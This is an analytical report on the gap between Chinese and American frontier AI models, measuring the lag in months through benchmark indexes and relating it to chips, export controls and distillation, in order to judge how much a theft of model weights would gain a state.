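# Will China and other states reach frontier AI on their own, and what does the timing mean for protecting model weights?

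## The question and the terms it needs

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models come from a few American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Chinese developers are some months behind. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability that any developer has reached at a given date. A trained model is a computer file, so a government can get a frontier model if its country's developers build one or its spies steal one. The value of a theft depends largely on how soon those developers would have succeeded on their own, so this timing affects how much effort American companies and the American government should put into guarding the file.

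Suppose a state steals a model in January that its own developers would have matched by July. The theft gained the state about six months, or three years if its developers would have needed that long. A short gain could matter as much as a long one if six months are enough to decide the contest, for instance because the state can use the model to break into an adversary's networks or to speed up work on the next model.

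Nobody can observe the July date, because it is what would have happened without the theft. Analysts have to infer it from the gap between the two countries' models, and "gap" can mean two things. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader reached the capability that the follower has now. The catch-up time is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current capability. The two are equal if the lag stays constant, but if the lag is growing, the catch-up time is longer. The January example requires a catch-up time, whereas most publicly quoted figures are lags.

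### Basic terms

A model's weights are the very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone with the file of weights and enough chips can run the model without the developer's permission or monitoring. One flagship model that a Chinese company planned for late 2026 has roughly 3 trillion parameters, the usual measure of a model's size, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters story from late November in The Business Times. At one byte per parameter, its weights take up about three terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

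Research secrets are the unpublished methods, data recipes and experimental results that a developer uses to build models. They are spread across code, internal documents and employees' knowledge. Stealing weights gives a thief one version of one model, while stealing research secrets helps the thief build later models. Building them still requires chips, data and staff.

Compute is the computing power available for experiments, training and running finished models. It comes from advanced chips, so since October 2022 the US government has used export controls to hold China back. These controls limit sales of the chips, their memory and the machines that make them.

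Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that also publishes on AI policy, a developer puts millions of questions to the stronger model, records the answers and any reasoning that comes with them, and trains its own model to imitate them. The developer never sees the stronger model's weights, but gets a different model with some of the same abilities at a fraction of the cost of developing them. Laboratories everywhere do this to a limited extent, according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026). The dispute between American and Chinese companies is over the scale of distillation and whether it is done with permission.

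An open-weight model has weights that its developer has published for anyone to download. Most leading Chinese developers publish their best models this way, while most leading American developers keep theirs closed. A government with no serious developer of its own can therefore download a strong Chinese model today and run it if it has the chips. Stealing a closed model would save that government only the wait for the next Chinese release, which may be far shorter than the time it would need to build a comparable model itself.

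The most important American developers here are OpenAI (ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI also have models near the top. The Chinese developers include large technology companies, chiefly Alibaba (Qwen), Tencent and ByteDance, and a group of younger firms: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi), MiniMax and Zhipu AI, which also trades as Z.ai (GLM). Xiaomi, better known for phones, has joined them with its MiMo models. These are commercial companies, though the Chinese state helps to finance and steer the industry. The distinction between state and company matters for the January example, in which a state steals a model that companies would otherwise have built.

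### What "independently" can mean

Whether China can reach the frontier independently depends on which kind of help the word is supposed to exclude.

If "on their own" excludes only stolen files, China appears to be close already. Its developers train their own models, and the public complaint from American companies and agencies in 2026 has been about distillation. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from advanced American models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Theft may also have contributed something. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an essay in the ChinaTalk newsletter, lists stolen weights and stolen secrets among the ways Chinese laboratories could benefit from American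 work, but does not estimate how much they have added.

A ChinaTalk essay estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese developers could not follow American laboratories so closely. The essay calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding in another's slipstream. Drafting is mainly distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, but a follower can also adopt methods that a leader has already proven, or buy training data months later for much less money. Chinese developers dispute how much they owe to drafting. Moonshot told China's *National Business Daily* in July 2026 that the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from original changes to the architecture, and Beijing has called the accusations baseless. Giulia Neaher, an analyst at the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington,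 also told DW that K3 owed a great deal to talent, infrastructure and resources.

China's prospects of reaching frontier AI independently are weakest if "independently" means without American chips. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power at the end of 2027, counting those that Chinese firms buy legally, smuggle or rent in data centres abroad. Renting can make it hard to say whether a model was developed independently. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives full of training data, planning to train a model on some 300 rented servers and fly home with it. They could have built such a model without stolen files, but not in that form without Nvidia chips. Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who is now Tencent's chief AI scientist, has said that the main technical obstacle to catching up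 is the lack of advanced chipmaking machines.

A theft should be valued against what the state would have done without it, and a state that has not stolen the weights will keep distilling and renting chips for as long as it can. The catch-up time in the January example therefore excludes stolen files and allows everything else. The stricter meanings help estimate how much longer catching up would take if American companies managed to stop distillation, or if Washington cut off the chips. An American measure that slows China's own developers also increases the number of months a stolen model would save them. Chip restrictions partly offset this effect, because running a stolen model also takes chips.

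### How opinion about the gap has moved

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, some experts put American technology three years or more ahead of China's, according to *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) in the *South China Morning Post*. DW puts China's earlier deficit at up to five years. Both figures are recollections from 2026 and neither is attributed to a named expert, so they are best read as evidence of the mood at the time. That mood had already shifted before the event most people remember. Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China who runs the Chinese start-up 01.AI, later said he had thought of the gap as six to nine months, with China behind in everything.

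In January 2025 DeepSeek, a company little known outside the industry, released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. It rivalled the best American models of this type. DeepSeek said that it had trained the model on less advanced chips, and the reported cost was about $6 million, while American companies were spending tens of millions. The investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's Sputnik moment. Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers use, lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day, the largest one-day loss for any company in the history of the American stock market. The export controls were supposed to have made such a model very difficult for a Chinese company to build, and many observers concluded that the controls had failed. In March Lee told Reuters that China was now probably three months behind in some core technologies and ahead in some areas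 (The Edge Malaysia, 2025).

People inside the Chinese industry were more cautious. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, gave a Chinese company less than a 20 per cent chance of surpassing OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years. Tang Jie of Zhipu warned that the gap might be widening. Yao was more optimistic and thought China could catch up in three to five years. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that executives there blamed limited computing capacity and the export controls. Companies short of chips have an interest in saying so, but they also had reasons to sound confident, since Zhipu and MiniMax together raised more than a billion dollars on the Hong Kong stock market at about the same time.

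Talk of near-parity came in July 2026, when Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models by their results on a range of tests, placed K3 third in the world, behind one model each from Anthropic and OpenAI. Alibaba previewed a new flagship the same month. On 22 July, Chow wrote that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks for the first time. The article discloses that Alibaba owns the newspaper that published it. Chow also quoted Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who doubted that anybody truly knew what was going on. By the middle of September, K3 had dropped to ninth place, behind newer American models, according to the Associated Press report *As the world debates the risks of AI* (ABC News, 2026). A follower looks closest to the leader just after releasing a model, so opinions formed then will tend to underestimate the gap.

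On 9 October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the performance gap between the two countries' top models at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. A percentage of a test score cannot be converted into months without knowing how fast scores rise, so this figure cannot be compared with the others.

Reports in November were more pessimistic about Chinese companies' progress. Anthropic and OpenAI had made distillation harder, and on 19 November an American rule took effect that requires licences for supplying Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in data centres abroad. The Business Times quoted unnamed people familiar with the companies, who said that Z.ai was behind schedule with its next flagship model and that Moonshot expected the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year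 or more if it lost all its overseas computing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that a lag of three to six months could grow to about nine if the limits on distillation remain effective. The article acknowledges that the ranking it cites had recently changed its method. If the anonymous sources are right, the November reports show that particular models are late. These delays may widen the gap, but none of the reports measured whether it had widened.

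Lee had changed his own figure again in an interview that month, putting Chinese open-weight models six to 12 months behind the largest American companies, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘Chinese companies are born to make money’*. That gap looks larger than the three months he gave in March 2025, yet the article presents it as a sign that China is quickly catching up. We can't tell much from the two figures about whether the gap is growing or shrinking, because the earlier one concerned some core technologies and the later one whole models.

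Zilan Qian, a researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, thinks the swings in opinion come more from anxiety than from evidence. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently put China months behind, but many in Washington are still reacting to the DeepSeek shock and suspect that the tests miss some hidden Chinese advantage. When Qian asked people there how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Anyone deciding how heavily to guard a model needs at least a rough answer, and can't get one from a stock market fall or a launch-day ranking.

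The analysis therefore starts by measuring the gap, explains it in terms of compute, borrowed American work and government support, and projects how it will change. It then considers what a thief would gain, how well developers protect their models, and how to choose a level of security while the future of the gap is uncertain.

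## Measuring how far Chinese models trail American ones

The lag is how long American developers took to get from the level of the best Chinese model to that of the best American one, and the catch-up time is how long Chinese developers will take to cover the same distance. Suppose the best Chinese model is 6 points behind on a capability scale, and the best American models have been gaining 14 points a year. The lag is 6/14 of a year, or about five months. If Chinese developers also gain 14 points a year, they will reach today's American level in about five months. At 10 points a year they would need just over seven months, and at 20 points a year less than four.

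The lag and the catch-up time are therefore equal only if Chinese models gain those points as fast as American models did. If AI systems take over much of the research and every developer speeds up, the catch-up time will be shorter than the lag, even if the American lead in points stays the same. An analyst can calculate the lag from past results but has to forecast the catch-up time.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

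Either calculation needs a scale on which a point represents about the same amount of progress at the top as at the bottom. A single benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) doesn't provide one, because the strongest models eventually all score just below 100 per cent. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

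The method comes from Item Response Theory, a branch of statistics for comparing people who have answered questions of differing difficulty. An independent analyst, scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains how it works for AI. Each model has one unknown number, its capability. Each benchmark has a difficulty, which is the capability a model needs to score 50 per cent, and a slope, which says how sharply scores rise with capability. Together they predict any model's score on any benchmark:

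expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A computer adjusts all these numbers until the predictions are as close as possible to the recorded scores. The models don't all have to be tested on every benchmark. A school could use the same method to compare pupils who sat different exams, as long as enough of them had sat more than one.

Epoch sets the scale's arbitrary units by fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first models that reason step by step, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, so one point equals a little under a month of American progress.

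An index like this hides differences between fields, since a model that is excellent at web design and mediocre at mathematics gets a single score somewhere in between. The scores also change as new results arrive. DeepSeek's V3.2 scored 144.6 in an earlier Epoch AI data set and 146.5 in the one from September 2026, a difference equal to about seven weeks of progress at the American rate. The index is therefore not precise enough to measure a lag to the nearest week.

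### A worked case: Kimi K3

When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, Epoch had not yet given it an ECI score. scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 (90 per cent confidence interval 153.9 to 158.2) from Epoch's first test results and some that Moonshot had published. The American frontier had passed 155.5 in early February, so K3 was about five months behind.

Epoch AI has since published an official score for K3, which was 157.3 in its data of 1 September, with a 90 per cent band from 154.7 to 159.7. That is almost two points above the preliminary figure, but the lag hardly changes, because K3 still falls between the same two OpenAI models. GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, scored 156.2, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, scored 158.6. The lag is 5.3 months counting from the release of GPT-5.3 Codex and 4.4 months counting from that of GPT-5.4 Pro.

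An analyst can fit a straight line through the American frontier scores instead of choosing between the American models that scored just above and just below a Chinese one. Epoch's line reaches K3's score around 10 February, which gives a lag of 5.1 months. The choice of model mattered more for DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025. R1 scored between OpenAI's o1-mini and o1, so its lag was 4.3 months measured from o1-mini's release or 1.1 months from o1's. A fitted line reduces the effect of individual release dates, but it can also hide a real break in the trend, as scaling01 acknowledges.

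The uncertainty in K3's score is a bigger problem. If its true capability is at the bottom of Epoch's band, it roughly matched a model that OpenAI released in December 2025, and the lag was about seven months. At the top of the band, the lag was under three months. The American scores are also uncertain, so the index supports little more precision than five months, give or take two.

The lag also grows with time between Chinese releases. When Moonshot announced K3, American models had passed its level 4.4 months earlier. By 1 September no Chinese model in Epoch's data had beaten K3, so the lag had grown to almost six months.

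The same model looked much closer to the leading American models on Artificial Analysis's index. The two models ranked above it, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had come out only 37 and seven days earlier, respectively. scaling01 used the index to calculate a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months. Results like these led to the talk of near-parity in July. Despite the doubts he expressed to Chow, Ryan Fedasiuk published a report that month titled "China has caught up with the US in frontier AI", according to Xataka's *China ha alcanzado a EEUU en IA de frontera*.

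The two indexes differ because they weight skills differently. Multi-step tasks and short coding problems make up 58 per cent of Artificial Analysis's index, by scaling01's count, and its compilers decide by hand how much each test counts. K3 is strong in those areas. It ranked first in front-end coding (building web pages), where its predecessor had been 18th, but only ninth in a ranking for general text, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model*. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. In July, a company could reasonably have concluded that China had caught up in building websites, but not in research mathematics. The ECI is the better guide to general capability because it takes the difficulty of each benchmark into account.

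### Other measurements

According to Epoch AI data that end in December 2025, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and the best Chinese models have trailed on the ECI by an average of seven months. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months, so K3's five-month gap is towards the short end.

Epoch AI has also found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have trailed closed ones by an average of four months and 8 ECI points. At 14 points a year, 8 points would be nearly seven months, so even one organisation's figures in points and in months can give different impressions. A Mozilla report also puts the gap at four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

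The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, found a longer lag in April 2026. It ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in cyber security, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI (2026) concluded that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. Its statistical model resembles Epoch's but has no slopes and weights the five fields equally. V4 Pro scored 800 on the resulting scale, and GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's newest model, scored 1,260. Every 200 points triple the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high.

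Epoch's data support the result from CAISI, an American government agency that might seem an interested party. Epoch scores V4 Pro at 149.2, just below GPT-5's 150. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days before V4 Pro, scored higher, at 151, and trailed American models by five to six and a half months. CAISI's estimate of the gap is therefore longer than some others partly because of which Chinese model it tested, although CAISI also reports that the American frontier tends to lead by about eight months.

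In cyber security the gap was four to seven months in July, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI gave GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June, 70 short tasks such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best American models from four months before. AISI also ran it through simulated break-ins, including a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI puts less weight on the break-ins because it has few of them, and a model may stall because it lacks persistence, not hacking skill. For most of 2025 AISI's tests had shown a gap of six to 10 months.

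Those results predate K3, which the two institutes then tested together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it significantly below the newest American models. One test used 41 vulnerabilities in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. The leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, while K3 beat GLM-5.2 but failed at the hardest levels, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Whatever K3's overall rank, a lag of six days or six weeks would poorly describe this cyber gap.

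Other widely quoted figures give the gap as a percentage. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, put the American lead at 2.7 per cent in March 2026. It used Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. In October Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research service, reported a lead of 3 per cent on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, down from about 9 per cent in May. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). Bloomberg's figure is probably the source of the 3 per cent that China Daily printed four days later.

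In late November, Artificial Analysis scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47, a gap of 18 points. But on 4 December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put the gap at 11 or 12 points. Artificial Analysis sometimes revises its index, so the figures may come from different versions. Both suggest that K3.1 Pro was well behind the leaders, but neither measures the lag in months.

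| Measurement | Date | Basis | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, best Chinese models | 2023 to 2025 | ECI | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI, best open-weight models | From January 2026 | ECI | 4 months on average |
| Stanford's AI Index | March 2026 | Users' votes on Arena | 2.7% |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | Tests in five fields, some unpublished | About 8 months |
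| AISI, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | July 2026 | Cyber tasks and simulated break-ins | 4 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3, from Epoch AI's scores | July 2026 | ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Kimi K3, calculated by scaling01 | July 2026 | Artificial Analysis's index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | October 2026 | LiveBench | 3% |
| Artificial Analysis, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Late November 2026 | Mixed index | 18 points (11 or 12 in EconoTimes) |

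### Why "3 per cent" and "eight months" can both be right

A test score cannot exceed 100 per cent, so differences between models' scores shrink as they approach that limit. Under the ECI formula, a model with a capability of 157 would score 93 per cent on a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.15, and a model with a capability of 163 would score 97. On a harder benchmark with a difficulty of 160 and the same slope, they would score 39 and 61. The same capability gap, about five months of American progress, would therefore appear as 4 points on the easier benchmark and 22 on the harder one.

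CAISI's results for real models show the same pattern. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 per cent on one mathematics competition, but on a private set of abstract puzzles V4 Pro scored 46 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 79. The mathematics competition is saturated, meaning that the best models score close to the maximum, so it can't show which of them is ahead. LiveBench, where the leaders score in the low eighties, may be approaching saturation.

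Arena's percentage means little because its ratings have no natural zero. If the leader's rating is about 1,500, a 2.7 per cent lead is roughly 40 points, and under the usual formula for such ratings the leader would win 56 out of 100 votes. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would cut the lead to about 1.6 per cent without changing those odds. Voters also ask many everyday questions that several models answer well, and they may prefer an answer for its tone or layout, so a model could be much better at difficult research and gain few votes from it.

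Developers choose which results to publish, and this can change the measured lag by months. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro looked about equal to American models from two months earlier. CAISI, which chose its tests before seeing the results, found a lag of eight months. Moonshot's 35 published results for K3 show it beating Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 tests and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but 24 of the 35 concerned vision or multi-step tasks, and none covered cyber security or very long documents.

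Developers can also tune models to well-known tests by training on similar tasks, and published questions can end up in the training data. Testers guard against this with private benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a public test of software engineering, V4 Pro scored 74 per cent against 81 for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, CAISI's private test in the same field, it scored 44 against 78. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, did about as well as V4 Pro on both tests, scoring 73 and 41. The simplest explanation for the wider gap on PortBench is therefore that the test is harder and separates the models better, although tuning may still have contributed to the results of V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini.

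To estimate the value of stealing model weights, an analyst needs the lag in months, measured on a broad set of difficult tests, preferably including some that developers have never seen. CAISI's figure comes closest, though it depends on a small set of tests and a Chinese model that was not the country's best. The ECI covers more models but draws partly on public benchmarks. The two measures point to a lag of roughly five to eight months for mid-2026, and the percentages add very little to that estimate.

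### What public scores leave out

Some testing practices can make the lag look longer than it is. AISI did not tune its testing methods to each open-weight model, so it probably underestimated the Chinese ones slightly. Testers also often run open-weight models on outside companies' servers, where a faulty setup can lower the scores. CAISI, which ran V4 Pro on cloud-based chips, checked for such faults by reproducing DeepSeek's published result on GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark.

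Comparisons that ignore the price and computing power needed to run a model can misstate the lag in either direction. The Chinese models are cheaper at advertised prices. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI would have paid $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2, so a comparison at equal spending would bring the Chinese models closer. But prices include a profit margin or a subsidy, and the computing power used per task matters more to a country short of chips. scaling01 argues that K3 needs more reasoning than American models to reach the same answer, and that it is probably larger than some models it beats. If so, K3's score understates how far China would trail at equal computing power. This remains unsettled because outsiders don't know the size of most American models.

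A benchmark score also describes only one copy of a model, while a government or company will want to run many at once. If two countries have equally capable models but one has ten times as many suitable chips, that country can use roughly ten times as many copies for software, research or hacking, even though the models' scores are the same. American companies have more and better chips, so benchmark scores understate the American lead.

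Models that developers withhold from the public also make the measured lag too short. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case. Anthropic's employees gained access to a version on 24 February 2026, and the company released it to selected outsiders on 7 April. It has no official ECI score, but scaling01 estimated a score of about 161 (90 per cent band: 158 to 166) by converting results from Anthropic's own version of the index. The best American model on general release on 24 February was GPT-5.3 Codex, at 156.2. If the February version was as good as the one Anthropic later described, which is uncertain, Anthropic's employees were using a model about four months ahead of anything the public could test.

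This barely affects K3's lag, since OpenAI's public models passed K3's score at about the same time. It will matter more when a Chinese model reaches 161. Based on general releases, that model's lag will be measured from 23 April, when GPT-5.5 Pro passed that score. Counting from Anthropic's internal use will make the lag two months longer. It also widens the difference between lag and catch-up time. On scaling01's trend lines, China was six months behind in July but would need 11 months from Mythos Preview's April release to match it.

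Chinese companies have unreleased models too, but this probably offsets only part of the bias, because American developers spend longer on safety tests before a release. scaling01 guesses that the longer testing adds about a month to the true lag. The months a theft would save should be counted from when the weights exist, because a thief does not have to wait for a release. Someone with access to Anthropic's systems in late February could have copied Mythos Preview six weeks before any outside customer used it.

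## Computing power and the lag it predicts

Chinese developers trail their American rivals by roughly five to eight months, although they have far less computing power. The American advantage is about 16 to 1 in installed chips, about 50 to 1 in chips produced each year, and about 10 to 1 in spending by individual companies. People often confuse these three ratios.

Analysts usually count chips in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022. A chip that can do twice as many 8-bit calculations per second as an H100 counts as two, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. The unit leaves out memory, networking and software, so it probably overstates the performance of chips from Huawei, China's leading chip designer, whose software is much less mature than Nvidia's.

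### Installed chips, yearly production and spending

80,000 Hours gives the 16-to-1 ratio for installed compute without naming a source. The closest match comes from adding up the chips each company owns. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Chinese companies held just over 5 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. The five American companies alone therefore had about 14 times as much compute as the Chinese companies.

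Sixteen to one is near the top of the plausible range, and other counts give smaller ratios. The Chinese 5 per cent excludes smuggled chips, which would add 3 per cent of the world's compute on the central estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) and bring the ratio down to about 9 to 1. A count by location, based on customs and production records, finds that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, or 7 to 1. None of these counts treats the chips that Chinese firms rent abroad as Chinese. The Federal Reserve (2026) also treats the figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds, because they cover only verified systems and China discloses little.

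The 50-to-1 ratio, which 80,000 Hours also gives without a source, compares the computing power that the two countries make. In a report updated in September 2026, Epoch AI compared the largest chip designer in each country. It estimates that Nvidia will ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s, and that Huawei will produce 1.5 million, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, a ratio of about 25 to 1. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made memory, it would produce so few chips that the ratio would be nearly 200 to 1. The 50-to-1 figure may come from comparing all the chip designers in both countries, but 25 to 1 is better documented.

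Production matters most for the future lag. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, so two-thirds of it was less than a year old by the end of the year. If China had to rely on its own chips, the installed ratio would move towards the production ratio within a few years.

The 10-to-1 ratio comes from Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and OpenAI spent even more. The ratio is weak evidence about Alibaba or ByteDance, which are much larger companies. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* cites public reports that Chinese companies as a whole spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025. The project, which forecasts AI progress, also estimates that sanctions make compute about 60 per cent more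 expensive for Chinese companies. Together these figures imply that American companies bought about six times as much compute.

American companies can concentrate far more computing power at a single site than Chinese companies can. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia cost $6.4 billion and holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. This is 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, which implies that Colossus 2 holds the equivalent of nearly 1.2 million H100s. China had made or legally imported about that many in total by the end of 2025.

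### China's four supplies of chips

Huawei makes more AI chips than any other Chinese company, but its output has relied on foreign parts. In 2024 it evaded export controls by using a shell company to buy about $500 million of processor wafers from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Chinese firms also stockpiled some 13 million stacks of foreign memory before an American ban took effect, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. Epoch AI also expects that, of Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year, only about 240,000 (16 per cent) will use fast Chinese-made memory and half will use a slower type. Chinese makers together delivered 1.65 million AI chips in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. Huawei therefore faces substantial domestic competition for the same scarce memory.

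China's legal purchases of AI chips have depended on repeated policy changes in Washington and Beijing. After Washington tightened its chip controls in October 2023, Nvidia designed a weaker chip for China, the H20. Chinese customers imported almost $18 billion worth, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, before the Commerce Department required licences for it in April 2025. Washington relented in July, but Beijing then restricted imports. President Trump agreed in December 2025 to allow sales of the more powerful H200, and formal approval followed in January 2026, but Beijing again intervened, telling its companies to hold off. Tom's Hardware reports that several months passed before they could order any, and then only for specific institutions and uses. Chinese firms have also bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards, which are built for gaming and design and fall just below the export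 limits.

The H200 decision could still matter a great deal. Three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029, according to *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so three million would provide more than three times the computing power of Huawei's expected output for 2026. The three million figure is a scenario for what Washington might permit, not a count of chips Nvidia has sold.

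Smuggling is harder to measure. Epoch AI estimated that about 530,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, based on reports of chips leaving legitimate supply chains, or about 700,000, based on reports of chips on sale in China. Its combined estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of all the compute in China, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected, and Epoch AI allowed for anything from 10 to 80 per cent.

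Chinese trade records show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysian records show only $0.6 billion of exports to China. After Malaysia began requiring export permits under American pressure, Chinese server imports from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent. This suggests that enforcement can work, though some smugglers may have switched routes.

80,000 Hours thinks renting is the biggest channel through which Chinese companies get access to top chips. Tencent has a deal to rent them from Oracle, ByteDance runs a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway, and most of the other rented chips are in Malaysia and Singapore. Renting was generally legal until the American licensing rule took effect on 19 November 2026.

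The rule is an official act, but the evidence for its effects is weaker. Unnamed sources told Reuters that Zhipu's next flagship model was late and blamed reduced access to advanced chips, though a model can be late for many reasons. Tom's Hardware relays a Bloomberg report that Asian data centres now have spare capacity. That would be expected if Chinese customers had stopped renting, but they may have found chips elsewhere. The effect on Chinese capabilities will be measurable only when the models companies are training now come out.

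### The two bottlenecks at home

An AI chip combines a processor, which does the calculations, with memory, which feeds it data. China has trouble making both.

Manufacturers print a processor's circuits onto silicon with light, and finer printing fits more transistors into the same area. The most advanced machines for this use extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML in the Netherlands builds them. The American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. SMIC, China's leading manufacturer, uses older machines and prints the finest layers in several passes, which is slower, costs more and produces more defective chips. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to produce its own advanced machines until after 2030.

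High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor. A model's weights have to pass from memory to the processor repeatedly as the model writes an answer, so a fast processor with slow memory spends much of its time idle. Three non-Chinese companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, supply Nvidia with HBM, and the United States has banned HBM sales to China since December 2024. The main Chinese producer, CXMT, devoted about 5,000 silicon wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects that to rise to 30,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028.

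This expansion will help Huawei less than it seems. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei can get from Chinese makers, and that Nvidia's chips have 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte. Multiplying the two gives the production ratio of nearly 200 to 1. By 2028 Nvidia should have only 11 times as much memory, but its chips will have nine times as much computing power per gigabyte, so the ratio will still be about 100 to 1. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would reach only 11 per cent of Nvidia's output in 2028.

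Electricity doesn't make up for this, although China generates about twice as much as the United States. Cheap power makes inefficient chips less of a problem, but Qian points out that the binding limit is the supply of advanced chips and memory.

With the Ascend 950DT, due in the fourth quarter of 2026, Huawei reserves scarce HBM for the work that needs it most. The table compares the chip with Nvidia's Rubin, using figures from Epoch AI and Tom's Hardware.

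| | Huawei Ascend 950DT | Nvidia Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit calculations per second | 2 quadrillion | 35 quadrillion (50 quadrillion when running models) |
| Memory | 144 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 TB/s | 19.2 to 22 TB/s |
| Link to other chips, each way | 1 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s |
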